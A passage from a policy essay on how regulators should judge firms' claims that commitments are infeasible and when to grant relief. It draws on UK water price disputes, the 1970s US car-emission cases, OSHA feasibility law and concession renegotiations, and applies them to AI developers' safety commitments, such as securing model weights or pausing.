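The CMA gave more weight to the averages, because a company's best year is poor evidence of what it can do every year. It set a first-year target of 8 minutes 25 seconds, which falls in nearly equal steps to five minutes in 2029–30. It kept that final target because the median company had forecast meeting it by then. The CMA rejected Southern's request to finish at 5 minutes 32 seconds, a figure Southern had taken from a single year's results.

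The reasoning was also partly financial. Ofwat's allowances for routine costs cover roughly the average level of service from previous years. A company that provides better service usually spends more and recovers the difference through rewards for beating its target. If the target is too strict for even good companies to earn rewards, they may never recover that extra spending. A company can therefore be right that a target is unreasonable even when some of its competitors have reached it.

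CCW, the customers' watchdog, objected that customers would pay now and get the improvement later. Another drawback is that the easier target applies only to companies that appealed, while those that accepted Ofwat's decision must still meet the five-minute target from the start. An AI regulator that found a deadline unachievable would do better to change it for every developer, because changing it only for those that disputed it would encourage them all to dispute every requirement.

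### South East Water's 33 minutes

South East Water asked for its own, much easier target, starting at 33 minutes and falling to eight. It blamed extreme weather and a lasting rise in demand since people began working from home, which had left its network with little spare capacity. Its best evidence was that none of its major interruptions had happened in its western region, where the network is more resilient, so it argued that its management could not be the cause.

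Ofwat compared South East with its neighbor, Affinity Water, which has the same weather. Affinity had cut its interruptions from more than 30 minutes in 2017–18 to about five in 2021–22, mainly, it said, by changing its staff, processes and systems, without much new construction. South East had done worse than the median company in each of the previous nine years, and several official reviews had found it poorly prepared for severe weather. In its plan for 2020 to 2025, South East aimed for four minutes by the end of that period, but it averaged 76 between 2020 and 2024.

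The CMA agreed with Ofwat that only "compelling evidence" could justify a special target for one company. If poor results earned an easier target, companies would have another reason to postpone maintenance. Ofwat applied this test by asking whether the company faced local conditions that its managers could not control and its funding did not cover, and whether it was taking reasonable steps to improve.

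The CMA accepted part of South East's case. Ofwat had given the company about £90 million to connect parts of its network, and the new pipes would take several years to finish, so the CMA agreed that South East needed an easier target until then. But the CMA did not accept the company's estimate that twelve projects would save about 26 minutes of interruptions. The projects included tankers and smart meters that ordinary funding already covered. The estimate also assumed that future incidents would be as bad as past ones, including some that better preparation could have made less severe.

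The industry had no established way to calculate the real benefit of such projects, so the CMA used a figure that South East had proposed in 2024, 12 minutes 22 seconds, the average of its three best recent years. South East objected that it had offered this figure under pressure from Ofwat. The CMA replied that without pressure, the company might well have asked for too much.

South East will probably miss even this target in the first year, since it reported 18 minutes for the first six months. The CMA knew this and said the target was not meant to predict South East's performance. Customers had already paid for better service, and the company's management might explain part of the shortfall. A firm can therefore truthfully say it will miss a target and still have no good claim to an easier one.

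### Southern Water's storm overflows

Storm overflows release sewage into rivers and the sea when sewers are too full. Southern wanted an easier limit on how often each of its overflows could spill. Part of the dispute was about arithmetic. Southern expected its monitors to record 17,027 spills from 976 overflows in the first year, but the monitors would be working only 97% of the time. Ofwat assumed that an overflow spills just as often when nobody is measuring it:

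spills per overflow = 17,027 ÷ (976 × 0.97) ≈ 17.99

Southern had corrected for missing data differently. It divided 17,027 by 976 to get 17.45, then added a fixed allowance of three spills, for a total of 20.45. It accused Ofwat of counting the missing data twice. The CMA found no double counting, because Ofwat had removed Southern's correction before applying its own. A dispute about what a firm can achieve may partly be a dispute about how to measure its performance.

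Ofwat had also compared Southern's timetable with those of other companies. Southern planned to deliver only 27% of its improvement by the fourth year, while the median English company planned 63%. Ofwat required 40%, the figure for the next slowest company, and the CMA thought this was fair.

During the appeal, Southern raised its requested first-year target from 20.45 spills to 28.89, arguing that two very wet years had made the old forecasts unrealistic. The CMA rejected this as well, reasoning that Southern should have allowed for bad weather in its plan and that Ofwat had given it £1.06 billion specifically to reduce spills. The supply interruptions target had no such extra funding, which is partly why the CMA eased that target but not the one for spills.

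| Target, first year → last year | Ofwat | Company's original request | CMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions, Anglian (minutes:seconds) | 5:00 → 5:00 | 8:43 → 5:00 | 8:25 → 5:00 |
| Interruptions, Southern | 5:00 → 5:00 | 9:18 → 5:32 | 8:25 → 5:00 |
| Interruptions, South East | 5:00 → 5:00 | 33:00 → 8:00 | 12:22 → 5:00 |
| Spills per storm overflow, Southern | 17.99 → 13.71 | 20.45 → 17.27 | 17.99 → 13.71 |

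Anglian had been among the best companies at preventing sewage from flooding gardens and other outdoor areas, and Ofwat had given it a stricter target than one based on the industry median. Anglian complained that this punished success and encouraged companies to aim for the middle, a problem known as the ratchet effect. This was a better argument than hardship, and it won Anglian a partial concession. The CMA set a new starting point halfway between Anglian's record and the median.

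### When nobody has met the standard

Comparisons with other firms are less useful when no firm has succeeded. The US Congress deliberately created this situation in 1970 by amending the Clean Air Act to require a 90% cut in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by the 1975 model year. Equitable Growth (2016) calls such laws "technology-forcing" because they set standards that no existing technology can meet and leave industry to find technology that can. *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a collection of industry predictions on the Cry Wolf Project's campaigning site, quotes the carmakers' association telling the Senate that manufacturers would have to shut down.

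Congress did provide a safety valve. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the standards for one year, but only if all four of these conditions held:

- The suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
- The company had made all good-faith efforts to meet the standards.
- The company had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough.
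- Neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor any other information indicated that the technology was available.

Ford, General Motors, Chrysler, International Harvester and Volvo applied in 1972. The EPA refused, mainly because it thought they had not met the third condition, and all but Volvo went to court. Judge Leventhal (1973) wrote in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* that the EPA had data on 500 test cars, only one of which had met the standards. None had met them after 50,000 miles, the distance for which the law required cars to comply.

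The EPA predicted that the companies would succeed anyway. It took a car's emissions after 4,000 miles and multiplied them by a factor for wear:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

To predict hydrocarbon emissions from Ford's cars as they aged, the EPA multiplied emissions at 4,000 miles by 0.80, meaning that the cars would get cleaner. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. If a car emitted 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles, its predicted final emissions would be 0.24 with the EPA's factor and 0.75 with the Academy's, so it would meet the limit of 0.41 only with the EPA's. The EPA never explained why there should be no deterioration. For General Motors, it had no suitable test car, so it combined the exhaust from a General Motors engine with results from catalytic converters fitted mostly to Fords.

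Leventhal divided the burden of proof according to who held the information. The companies knew how their cars performed, so they had to present evidence first, and they had supplied all the available data. Their tests showed that the technology was probably not available. The EPA could still reject that conclusion based on a prediction, which could assume improvements during the two years before production began. But because the EPA had made the prediction, it had to show that its method was reliable, and it had not done so.

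The court also considered the consequences of a mistake when deciding how much proof to require. Wrongly granting a delay would do little harm, because the 1974 rules had already removed most of the pollution and the delay would last only a year. It could be worse to refuse a delay that was needed. About one in seven American jobs depended on cars, so nobody believed the government would stop production. It would instead relax the standard at the last minute. Ford, which had made the most progress, would then have spent heavily on cleaner cars that drove less well, and its slower competitors would have gained from failing to meet the standard.

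The court did not give the companies everything they wanted. Leventhal was inclined to agree with the EPA that the standards counted as feasible as long as the industry could meet basic demand for cars, even with fewer models and engines. The court declined to order a suspension because the EPA had not yet ruled on the companies' good faith or the public interest. It gave the agency 60 days to decide again and suggested a temporary standard, stricter than the old one, as an alternative to a complete reprieve.

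Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but thought judges should not assess deterioration factors themselves. He would have required the EPA to open its method to challenge and cross-examination before it decided, so that experts could find the mistakes. This seems the better approach for AI, because few judges could tell a good test of a model from a bad one.

In April 1973 the EPA granted the delay and set temporary limits, which were tighter in California. Most new cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. Lead in gasoline ruins the converters, and no carmaker could solve that problem alone, so the EPA issued rules in 1974 requiring unleaded fuel for cars fitted with them, as *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* recounts. The court had insisted that it did not support further delay, but Congress and the EPA kept postponing the full standards. The hydrocarbon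 standard took effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide standard in 1981.

The carmakers were therefore probably right that they could not meet the standards in 1975, but wrong that the law would close their factories. Cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026). Congress would have done great damage if it had taken the carmakers' claim about the 1975 deadline to mean that the technology could never meet the standards.

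### Feasible for a firm or for an industry

US workplace-safety law separates whether anyone can do the work from whether firms can afford it, two questions that firms tend to conflate. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must protect workers from toxic substances as far as is "feasible". In *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), a federal appeals court reviewed OSHA's decision to cut the permitted amount of lead in workplace air from 200 micrograms per cubic meter to 50.

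The court held that a limit is technologically feasible if there is a reasonable possibility that a typical firm can meet it in most of its operations. OSHA may demand a level that no factory has ever reached if it has substantial evidence that companies working hard and in good faith could develop a way to reach it. The rule stands even if a few operations cannot meet the limit, because workers there can wear respirators.

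To show that a rule is economically feasible, OSHA has to estimate its costs and show that they will probably not threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure. A rule can meet this test even if it is expensive and bankrupts some weaker firms. The court upheld the lead limit for several industries, including smelting and battery making, which had years to comply. It sent the limit back to OSHA for many others because the evidence was too weak.

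The Supreme Court considered the meaning of "feasible" the next year in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan*, a case about cotton dust, which damages textile workers' lungs. The manufacturers wanted OSHA to show that the benefits of its rule justified the costs. The Court refused to require this, reasoning that "feasible" means capable of being done and that Congress had already decided to put workers' health first.

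These tests define infeasibility much more strictly than companies usually do. Under the workplace cases, a rule is not infeasible just because it burdens one firm, so a developer does not show infeasibility by saying that a safeguard would make it lose its lead over competitors. However, the tests were designed for rules that bind a whole industry. A promise that binds only one developer raises further questions about its rivals, which are part of the problem of competition.

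### The questions in order

Together, these cases suggest five questions for a regulator. The regulator should first settle exactly what the firm promised and how to measure it. Otherwise, the two sides may argue about different things, as Southern and Ofwat did over missing data.

| Question | Where it mattered | Evidence the firm should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone done it? | Affinity's improvement on interruptions | Results from similar firms, and any difference that explains the gap |
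| What did the firm spend, and when did it start? | South East's poor preparation; the carmakers' good faith | Budgets, staff numbers and dates |
| What would more time or money change? | South East's new pipes; the delay for 1975 cars | A plan in separate parts, each with a cost and a date |
| Is a substitute available? | Temporary limits for cars; respirators | Tests of the next-best safeguard against the same danger |
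| Can the activity stop instead? | Car production, which nobody would really have halted | Who would be harmed by stopping, and for how long |

Checking the records before making a forecast saves effort. If a similar firm has already done the work, the claim of infeasibility fails unless the firm making it can point to a relevant difference, and the regulator may never need a forecast. Forecasts are also the least reliable kind of evidence here, so they come after records of what people have actually done.

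A negative answer to the opening question doesn't by itself show that a commitment is infeasible, because firms may never have tried to meet it. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. If every firm in an industry avoids a problem, none of them can fairly cite the others' lack of progress as evidence that it can't be solved.

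A firm's poor record also does not make its claim false. South East could not have reached five minutes in its first year, whoever was to blame. The record helps in deciding how far to trust the firm's estimates and who should bear the cost of the delay. Suppose a safeguard takes four years to build, and a developer that promised it in 2023 begins work in 2025. It will finish in 2029 instead of 2027, and the two-year delay is its own fault. To make it easy to check when work began, a regulator could require developers to keep dated spending records from the day they make a promise.

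### Protecting model weights from the most capable states

Suppose a developer has promised to secure a model's weights against the most capable states, or stop work on the model, if the model could greatly help someone build a biological weapon. Tests suggest that the model has this ability. The developer then announces that such security is impossible.

The regulator has to start with the wording, because "the most capable states" could mean two quite different things. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each level should usually defeat.

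| Level | Attacker | Approximate size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

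In February 2026, Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that such security was not yet possible. RAND was referring only to level 5, so a developer that promised level 4 cannot rely on that judgment. The rest of this example assumes the developer promised level 5.

*Has anyone done what the commitment requires?* RAND judged in 2024 that no one had, and no leading AI developer is known to have claimed to since. Intelligence agencies come closest, but some have lost secrets even though they can keep them on isolated networks. A developer that sells access to a model has to keep it connected to customers. This evidence is consistent with the claim that the commitment is infeasible, but RAND's judgment is now more than two years old, so the regulator should ask for a new one from someone with no stake in the answer.

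The regulator would examine the security team's budget, any requests that managers turned down, and when the firm began serious work on level 5. It should also look at the easier levels. If a developer still lets hundreds of employees copy the weights, the hardest problems are not yet what holds it back. Anthropic's decision in 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats its own standard covers suggests that even parts of level 3 are difficult.

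*What would more time or money change?* The developer should divide the job into parts. It can buy some of them now, such as stricter limits on who can access the weights. Others may need new hardware, or help from intelligence agencies that know how other states attack, and the developer could not get these quickly by spending more. Karnofsky was defending a weaker promise when he said that protection against state attackers might take Anthropic years, but his view implies that time is the main obstacle. Government help could shorten the wait, much as the rules on unleaded fuel removed an obstacle for carmakers.

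*Is a substitute available?* A limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights would slow a theft, unlike a filter that refuses dangerous questions, which a thief who has the weights can remove. If the weights take up two terabytes and data can leave at ten megabytes a second, a thief could copy them in a little over two days. At a hundredth of that speed, copying them would take about 230 days, and the developer would have far more time to notice. A state might still find another way in, such as bribing someone to carry out a disk. Level 4 security with such a limit would reduce the risk considerably but would not fulfill the promise.

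*Can the activity stop instead?* The developer has shown that nobody can currently build the safeguard, but it can still keep its promise by stopping the activity that requires it. It can keep the model off the market, halt its training, and delete the weights or move them to guarded offline storage. Halting training alone would not be enough, because a thief can steal the weights of an unfinished model too.

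### Stopping as a way to comply

An if-then commitment gives the developer more than one way to comply. It keeps the promise if any one of these is true:

- The model is below the threshold.
- The safeguard is in place.
- The work has stopped.

A developer can meet the commitment by building the safeguard, keeping the model below the threshold, or stopping, so the commitment is impossible only if the developer can do none of these. If the safeguard is proven impossible and the model is above the threshold, the developer has to stop. The option of stopping exists for cases where the safeguard cannot be built, so finding that it cannot be built is hardly a reason to abandon the commitment.

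A water company can rarely stop, because turning off the supply would cause the harm its targets are meant to prevent. The carmakers could have stopped in theory, but the court saw that no government would let them. The pauses of 2026 showed that stopping is far less drastic for an AI developer that can keep selling its old models, though no developer has yet stopped for several years.

Stopping can be impossible. If a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies that people around the world now have. If hospitals depend on a model that turns out to be dangerous, switching it off at once could kill patients, and the developer may need time to move the hospitals to another model. Both difficulties arise after release, which is a good reason to apply the commitment before release.

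A developer that says stopping would cost too much should have to produce economic evidence, such as its cash reserves, revenue from its existing models and the likely length of the pause. Under the workplace-safety tests, a rule for all developers could be feasible even if it drove some of them out of business. The developer may be right that its pause would achieve nothing because careless rivals would continue, but that does not show that it is unable to pause.

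The option of stopping also means that a regulator may not need to settle whether the claim is true. Suppose that waiting for level 5 security would cost the developer $3 billion, while going ahead without it creates a 1% chance of a theft that does $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, whether or not the safeguard is possible. On these figures, the expected damage exceeds the cost of waiting, so the regulator should refuse permission to proceed even if it believes the developer.

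If the expected damage were only $1 billion, the truth of the claim would matter a great deal. Refusing a true claim would cost $3 billion to prevent $1 billion of damage. Refusing a false one would cost little, since the developer could build the safeguard and carry on. Ignoring the price of the safeguard itself, the regulator should let the developer proceed if

probability that the claim is true × $3 billion > $1 billion

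or, in other words, if the claim is more than one-third likely to be true. The regulator won't know these figures precisely, and the chance of a theft is especially hard to estimate. But the calculation shows why it should not simply copy the carmakers' case, where a mistaken delay meant one more year of slightly dirtier air. Nobody can recover stolen weights, so a developer that wants to proceed without the promised security should have to prove much more than the carmakers did.

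## What relief to give, and on what terms

After testing an infeasibility claim, a regulator still has to decide how to respond. The firm may have proved its claim, or it may have failed to prove it and still be unable to comply, like South East Water, which was going to miss even its eased target. Relief means any easing of a commitment. The regulator can refuse it or choose from several kinds.

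| Response | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hold firm | Southern Water's target for storm overflows | The firm runs out of money or stops investing |
| Allow more time | The carmakers' extra year | The firm asks again when the year is up |
| Lower the target | South East Water's 12-minute target for interruptions | Customers get less than they paid for |
| Accept undertakings in place of a penalty | Anglian Water's £62.8 million package | The firm promises work it already owed |
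| Replace the owners | The proposed rescue of Thames Water | New investors demand concessions before they pay |
| Take control | Special administration, in which a court appoints someone to run the company | The government has to finance it |

A regulator can accept a company's undertaking to put things right itself and still make it pay more than it would have been fined. In September 2025 Ofwat accepted packages from Anglian and South West Water, after finding that both had neglected their sewage works. Anglian's package cost £62.8 million, 10% more than the £57.1 million it would have been fined, and South West's cost £24 million, 26% more than the £19 million it would have been fined. The Treasury would have kept the fines, but the companies have to spend the packages on local rivers and sewers, in addition to the investment they need to end the breaches.

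### The soft budget constraint

Refusing relief can ruin a firm the public needs, but granting it leads every firm to expect it. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called the second problem the soft budget constraint and described it in *Economics of Shortage* (1980). Hungary's state-owned firms were supposed to cover their costs. When they did not, the state gave them a subsidy, a tax concession or a loan, and managers learned that losses would not force the firm to close. Kornai worried about this expectation of rescue because it changes how managers behave long before their firms need help.

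The rescuer can be rational. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) explains why with a model of lending. Suppose a bank has lent £100 million to a project that turns out badly. If the bank stops lending, it gets nothing back. If it lends another £50 million, it will recover £70 million. It therefore lends the £50 million, although it would never have agreed at the start to pay £150 million for a return of £70 million. A borrower who can foresee this has less reason to avoid bad projects.

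A regulator is in the same position once a utility has failed. Suppose a water company can spend £150 million on maintenance or neglect its pipes and certainly miss its targets. Its expected loss from neglect is

expected loss = q × R + (1 − q) × L

Here q is the chance that the regulator gives relief, R is what the relief costs the company, and L is what the company loses if the regulator refuses. If L is £500 million, relief is free, and the company puts its chances of getting relief at 90%, it would expect neglect to cost £50 million on average, £100 million less than maintaining its pipes.

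The regulator could correct this by refusing relief more often, since maintenance becomes cheaper for the company when the chance of relief falls below 70%. But a regulator facing a company that is about to collapse may be unable to refuse, whatever it said beforehand. The regulator can instead charge for relief. If the chance of relief stays at 90%, maintenance is cheaper as long as relief costs the company more than about £111 million. Above £150 million, maintenance is cheaper even if relief is certain.

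### Renegotiated contracts in Latin America

The best-known evidence on how often firms get relief comes from concessions, contracts that let a private company run a public service for a fixed period, often 20 or 30 years. In *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004), the World Bank economist J. Luis Guasch examined more than 1,000 concessions that Latin American and Caribbean governments awarded between 1985 and 2000, and found that about 30% had been renegotiated. The rate varied widely between sectors, and the 30% figure includes telecommunications, where renegotiation was very rare.

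| Sector | Share renegotiated | Average time from award to renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 10% | |
| Transport | 55% | 3.1 years |
| Water and sanitation | 74% | 1.6 years |
| All sectors | 30% | 2.2 years |

The company asked for the renegotiation in 61% of cases, the government in 26%, and both in the rest. The results mostly favored the companies. 69% of the renegotiations delayed the investment they had promised, and 62% reduced it. Prices to customers rose in 62% and fell in 19%.

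When a water company needs new terms nineteen months into a thirty-year contract, unforeseen events are probably not the reason. Guasch suspected that many companies had bid low to win, expecting to improve the terms once the government had no other operator to turn to. Governments had renegotiated 46% of the contracts they awarded by competitive bidding, but only 8% of those they awarded by direct negotiation, where the company had less need to promise too much. Renegotiation was also less common where a regulator existed (17%) than where none did (61%).

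These are simple comparisons, and the countries without regulators may have had other troubles. Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2008) tried to separate the causes in *Renegotiation of Concession Contracts in Latin America*, using 307 water and transport contracts in five countries. A regulator still made companies less likely to request renegotiation. But economic shocks and contract design also mattered, so some companies were asking for relief because their circumstances had really changed.

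Governments sometimes want to renegotiate too. Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2009), in *Soft Budgets and Renegotiations in Public-Private Partnerships*, studied 50 Chilean concessions and argued that renegotiation had let the government order extra building work without counting it against its spending limits. The company made up for its low bid, ministers got the roads they wanted, and future users and taxpayers paid. So Guasch's figures can't all be evidence of companies outmanoeuvring officials, but they do suggest that the parties to a long contract treat its terms as provisional when nobody outside the bargain has to approve a change.

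### Thames Water asks for leniency

Thames Water serves about 16 million people in and around London. It owed £19.81 billion at the end of September 2026, according to *Thames Water Debt Reaches £19.81 Billion as Ofwat Reviews Rescue Plan* (EconoTimes, 2026). Its shareholders gave up on it in 2024, and it lost the credit rating its licence requires. Ofwat let it keep operating in return for undertakings to repair its finances.

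In May 2025 Ofwat fined Thames Water £122.7 million, an industry record, with £104.5 million for failures in its sewage operations and £18.2 million for dividends it should not have paid. Thames had not offered an acceptable package of redress, according to Envirotec's *Thames Water receives £122.7m fine in reported sewage spills crackdown* (2025), so it did not get the treatment that Anglian and South West later received.

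The fine was due in August, but that month Ofwat (2025) agreed to let Thames pay 20%, or £24.5 million, by the end of September. The remaining £98 million would be due 30 days after a financial restructuring or the end of a special administration, and no later than March 31, 2030. This was also a form of relief, but a modest one, because Thames still owed the whole amount.

The bigger request came from the company's lenders, who in practice had taken the shareholders' place. In June 2025 a consortium of them, now called London & Valley Water, offered new money if regulators would take what it considered a realistic view and Ofwat would reset the performance targets and penalties. It argued that pollution, the condition of the pipes and customer service would probably get worse otherwise. Steve Reed, then Environment Secretary, replied that Thames should face "the same consequences as any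 other water company", according to *Government will not be lenient with Thames Water creditors, suggests Reed* (Speare-Cole, 2025).

Thames had meanwhile asked Ofwat to refer its price control to the CMA, as five other companies did. But in March 2025 it agreed with Ofwat to postpone the reference, and Thames Water (2025) listed two further postponements that year. The other five had to publish evidence for each target and answer Ofwat's objections to it. Thames and its creditors made their case in private talks, so outsiders have had much less chance to judge which targets it really could not meet.

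### How strong is the "doom loop" argument?

The creditors argue that fines take money a failing company needs for repairs, which leads to more failures and more fines. In *Reject Thames Water investors and ensure new regulation* (2026), the MPs on the EFRA Committee accepted that Thames was in such a loop and expected it to incur more than £900 million in penalties over five years.

That is about £180 million a year. Ofwat allowed Thames to spend £20.5 billion over the same five years, or £4.1 billion a year, so the penalties equal roughly 4% of its budget. The loss would matter, but Thames would struggle even if Ofwat never fined it again, because its debts cost it far more. Westminster Brief's *Future of Thames Water* reports that one MP told the Commons the company had paid £338 million in interest in six months of 2025.

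The argument also assumes that the money for fines must come out of the repair budget. Fines are meant to fall on owners, to give them a reason to run the company better. If the owners have left and nobody will replace them, the company can pay only by spending less on something else. New investors who put in enough money to cover both the fines and the repairs would break the loop without a waiver.

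### From the "best and final" offer to December

In March 2026 the consortium made what it called its best and final offer. Mitchell, in *London & Valley Water ups equity for Thames but pursues concessions*, put it at £3.35 billion of equity and up to £6.55 billion of new debt. Ofwat was then reported to be preparing to accept undertakings from Thames in place of any new fines until 2030. According to City AM's *Thames Water could dodge fines under controversial new Ofwat deal*, Ofwat would still investigate breaches, but Thames would spend the money on fixing them instead of on fines. Targets for pollution and leakage would be suspended or heavily modified. The Environment Agency could still fine the company and prosecute it.

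Critics called this a "regulatory holiday", with some justification. Ofwat had negotiated Anglian's undertakings after an investigation, for known breaches, at a price above the fine. Thames, by contrast, would have known years in advance that it would pay only to fix any future breach, which it already had a duty to do. In the formula for neglect, R would have been close to zero and q close to 100%.

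On June 16 Emma Reynolds, who had succeeded Reed, told the Commons that the offer did not go far enough. She said it would impose undue costs on customers and delay infrastructure and environmental improvements, and she was not convinced by the request for lower performance standards. Her letter to Ofwat was not an order, but the consortium could hardly expect Ofwat to ignore it. By July the consortium was working on a better offer, which Thames's board recommended to Ofwat on December 1.

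| Subject | Spring 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New equity | £3.35 billion | £3.5 billion |
| New debt | Up to £6.55 billion | Up to £6.55 billion |
| Senior debt written off | About 30% | About 40%, or £6.4 billion |
| Future fines from Ofwat | Undertakings in their place until 2030 | A reserve of £1.47 billion to pay them |
| Government's role | No special stake | A golden share |

The 10 extra percentage points of written-off debt are worth about £1.6 billion, so the offer Reynolds turned down was evidently not the best available. The creditors may have improved it for other reasons, since the company's finances were getting worse and each month of talks added interest. But a better offer is what one would expect if the creditors had been asking for more relief than they needed.

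Wraight (2026), in *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat*, reports that the investors would also write off about £1 billion of junior debt in full and pay all outstanding Ofwat fines without recovering the money from customers. Thames would pay no dividend until it left Ofwat's special oversight or returned to the stock market, whichever came first. It expects to leave oversight no earlier than April 2035. The stock market exception matters because investors could list the company early and sell their shares at a profit before the turnaround was complete.

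The reserve for fines, described in EconoTimes' *Lenders Propose £10 Billion Package to Avert Thames Water Nationalization* (2026), is a good answer to the doom loop. It is larger than the penalties the MPs expected, and Thames could pay fines from it without touching the repair budget. But it deters failure only if the investors get back whatever is not spent on fines. If they lose the money whether or not Thames is fined, they have no more reason to avoid a fine than they would under a waiver.

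A golden share is a special stake that lets a government block certain decisions, which here would be major asset sales and foreign takeovers. The consortium said the government could also use it to enforce the new shareholders' undertakings, according to Reuters' *Thames Water's creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026). That helps only if ministers are willing to be strict with a company they have just worked hard to save.

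The offer still involves relief, since it depends on changes to the price control, and planned spending is £0.6 billion above what Ofwat allowed. As of December 3, Ofwat was still reviewing the offer. If Ofwat is in favour, it must consult the public, and a court must approve the restructuring. To give Thames time to get that far, its creditors are due to vote on December 17 on postponing debt payments from March 2027 to March 2028, with a court hearing on January 13.

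### A regime for failing companies

Thames and its creditors have been improvising for eighteen months, partly because Britain had no settled procedure for a water company that is failing but solvent. Ofwat put Thames in a "turnaround oversight regime" in 2024 and later appointed an independent monitor. Ofwat's interim chief executive, Walters (2026), told MPs that to leave the regime Thames must achieve lasting improvements in service, show that its investment programme is on course and put its finances in order. The regime brings closer scrutiny, but it does not change who governs the company or what Ofwat can order it to do.

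The Independent Water Commission proposed a stronger version, in which a new regulator, whose supervisors would know each company well, could step in earlier and direct a failing company to take particular actions. It also thought the company might need some forbearance, meaning regulators would hold back from fines while it recovered. The government accepted many of the Commission's recommendations in a white paper in January 2026, and Reynolds promised a bill with new powers to turn round companies that perform poorly.

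The EFRA Committee supports earlier intervention and powers of direction, but it rejects forbearance because the public would see it as rewarding failure. That objection is fair for the spring offer for Thames, but weaker against forbearance that costs the owners as much as the fines would have. The committee itself also has little faith in fines. Its *Reforming the water sector* (2026), published in November, called for faster turnaround regimes and a real threat of special administration instead of ever larger penalties.

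Supervisors in the new system who work closely with a company may come to see its problems as the company does. The committee wants strict recruitment rules and government audits to prevent this. In *Water reform*, a commentary for the Institute for Government, Gill and Haile doubt that the regulator could easily find and keep enough experts, especially while merging several existing bodies. A regulator with too few experts would have trouble judging whether a company that asks for forbearance needs it.

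### Special administration as a last resort

When a water company becomes insolvent, the government or Ofwat can ask the High Court to put it into special administration. The court appoints an administrator, who keeps the water running while the company restructures its debts or finds a buyer. Unlike in a nationalisation, the government does not own the company. It finances the administrator and tries to recover its money when the company is sold. According to City AM, this kind of regime has been used only once, for an energy supplier in 2021.

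The law also allows special administration for poor performance, if a company seriously breaches its main duties or an enforcement order. The EFRA Committee found this test so vague that a government using it would risk a long legal fight, and considered insolvency the only credible route. Ministers have described the bar as high. Good Law Project's *Thames Water* (2026) disagrees, arguing that Thames has been in fundamental breach of its licence for more than two years and survives only because Ofwat accepted its recovery plan, so Ofwat could make it insolvent at once by declaring that the plan had failed. No court has ruled on this.

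The state of this last resort affects every negotiation that comes before it. A regulator should accept relief only if it costs the public less than the best alternative:

largest concession worth making = cost to the public of refusing

Suppose creditors ask for concessions worth £3 billion. If refusing would lead to a chaotic collapse that cost the public £8 billion, the regulator has to agree, and the creditors could have asked for more. If refusing would lead to an orderly special administration that cost a net £1 billion, the regulator should refuse, and creditors who know this won't ask for more than £1 billion. The regulator therefore only has to be ready to use special administration, and may never need to.

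Governments can make refusing relief less damaging by preparing for it. Britain hired FTI Consulting in 2025 to plan for a special administration of Thames, which was probably worth doing even if the plan is never used. Clearer legal triggers would also help. The creditors argue that special administration would disrupt the company and harm customers. They may be right about the disruption, but they also stand to lose a great deal in special administration, and their willingness to write off another £1.6 billion suggests they very much want to avoid it.

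### Six terms for relief

The experience of Thames and of Latin America suggests what a regulator should ask for when it does give way.

It should publish its reasons, because other firms will read the decision as a guide to their own chances. The campaign group We Own It warns in *Our response to Defra's letter denying government can BLOCK deal* that relief for Thames Water would lead every English water company to lobby for the same. Naming the exceptional facts makes it harder for other firms to claim that they qualify, while a vague decision or a private deal encourages them to try.

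Relief should also end on a stated date, which should depend on the obstacle. If new pipes will take three years, the firm should get three years. In the meantime, the public needs interim safeguards, such as the temporary limits that American carmakers had to meet in 1975. Without them, a firm that cannot fully meet its commitment would be allowed to do nothing until the relief ends.

Relief has to cost the firm something, for the reason given in the formula for neglect. How much depends on who caused the difficulty. A firm that put off the work should pay at least what it saved by the delay, but a firm that suffered an unforeseeable shock need not pay that much.

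Relief should also not leave a firm better off than competitors that complied. Suppose two developers promise the same safeguard by January. One delays its new model for six months to finish the safeguard and gives up $300 million in profit. The other gets six months' relief and sells its model immediately. Unless the relief costs the second developer at least $300 million, the first is worse off for keeping its promise and is unlikely to keep the next one.

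The last condition is that the original duty returns automatically unless the regulator acts to extend the relief. That way, the duty returns even if the regulator is too busy or nervous to act. If the regulator had to restore the duty itself, it would face the same pleas and fear of ruining the firm as before. California approved deficient wildfire plans on the understanding that companies would improve them, then kept renewing the companies' safety certificates whether or not they had improved the plans.

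When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it published its reasons but set no date for restoring the old promises. Because it was giving relief to itself, no other party was in a position to insist on a date.

### The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules

The EU has already given AI companies relief on a large scale. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or help decide who gets credit. Providers must manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. The duties were to begin on August 2, 2026, and a year later for AI inside products such as medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed the first date by sixteen months, to December 2, 2027, and the second by twelve, to August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

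The European Commission's main reason was that the European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline for the technical standards, which tell companies in practical terms how to meet their duties. Several governments had also not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. A company could therefore have faced a legal duty with no agreed way to show that it had complied. This is a fairly good claim that compliance is impossible to measure, since companies did not control the timetable.

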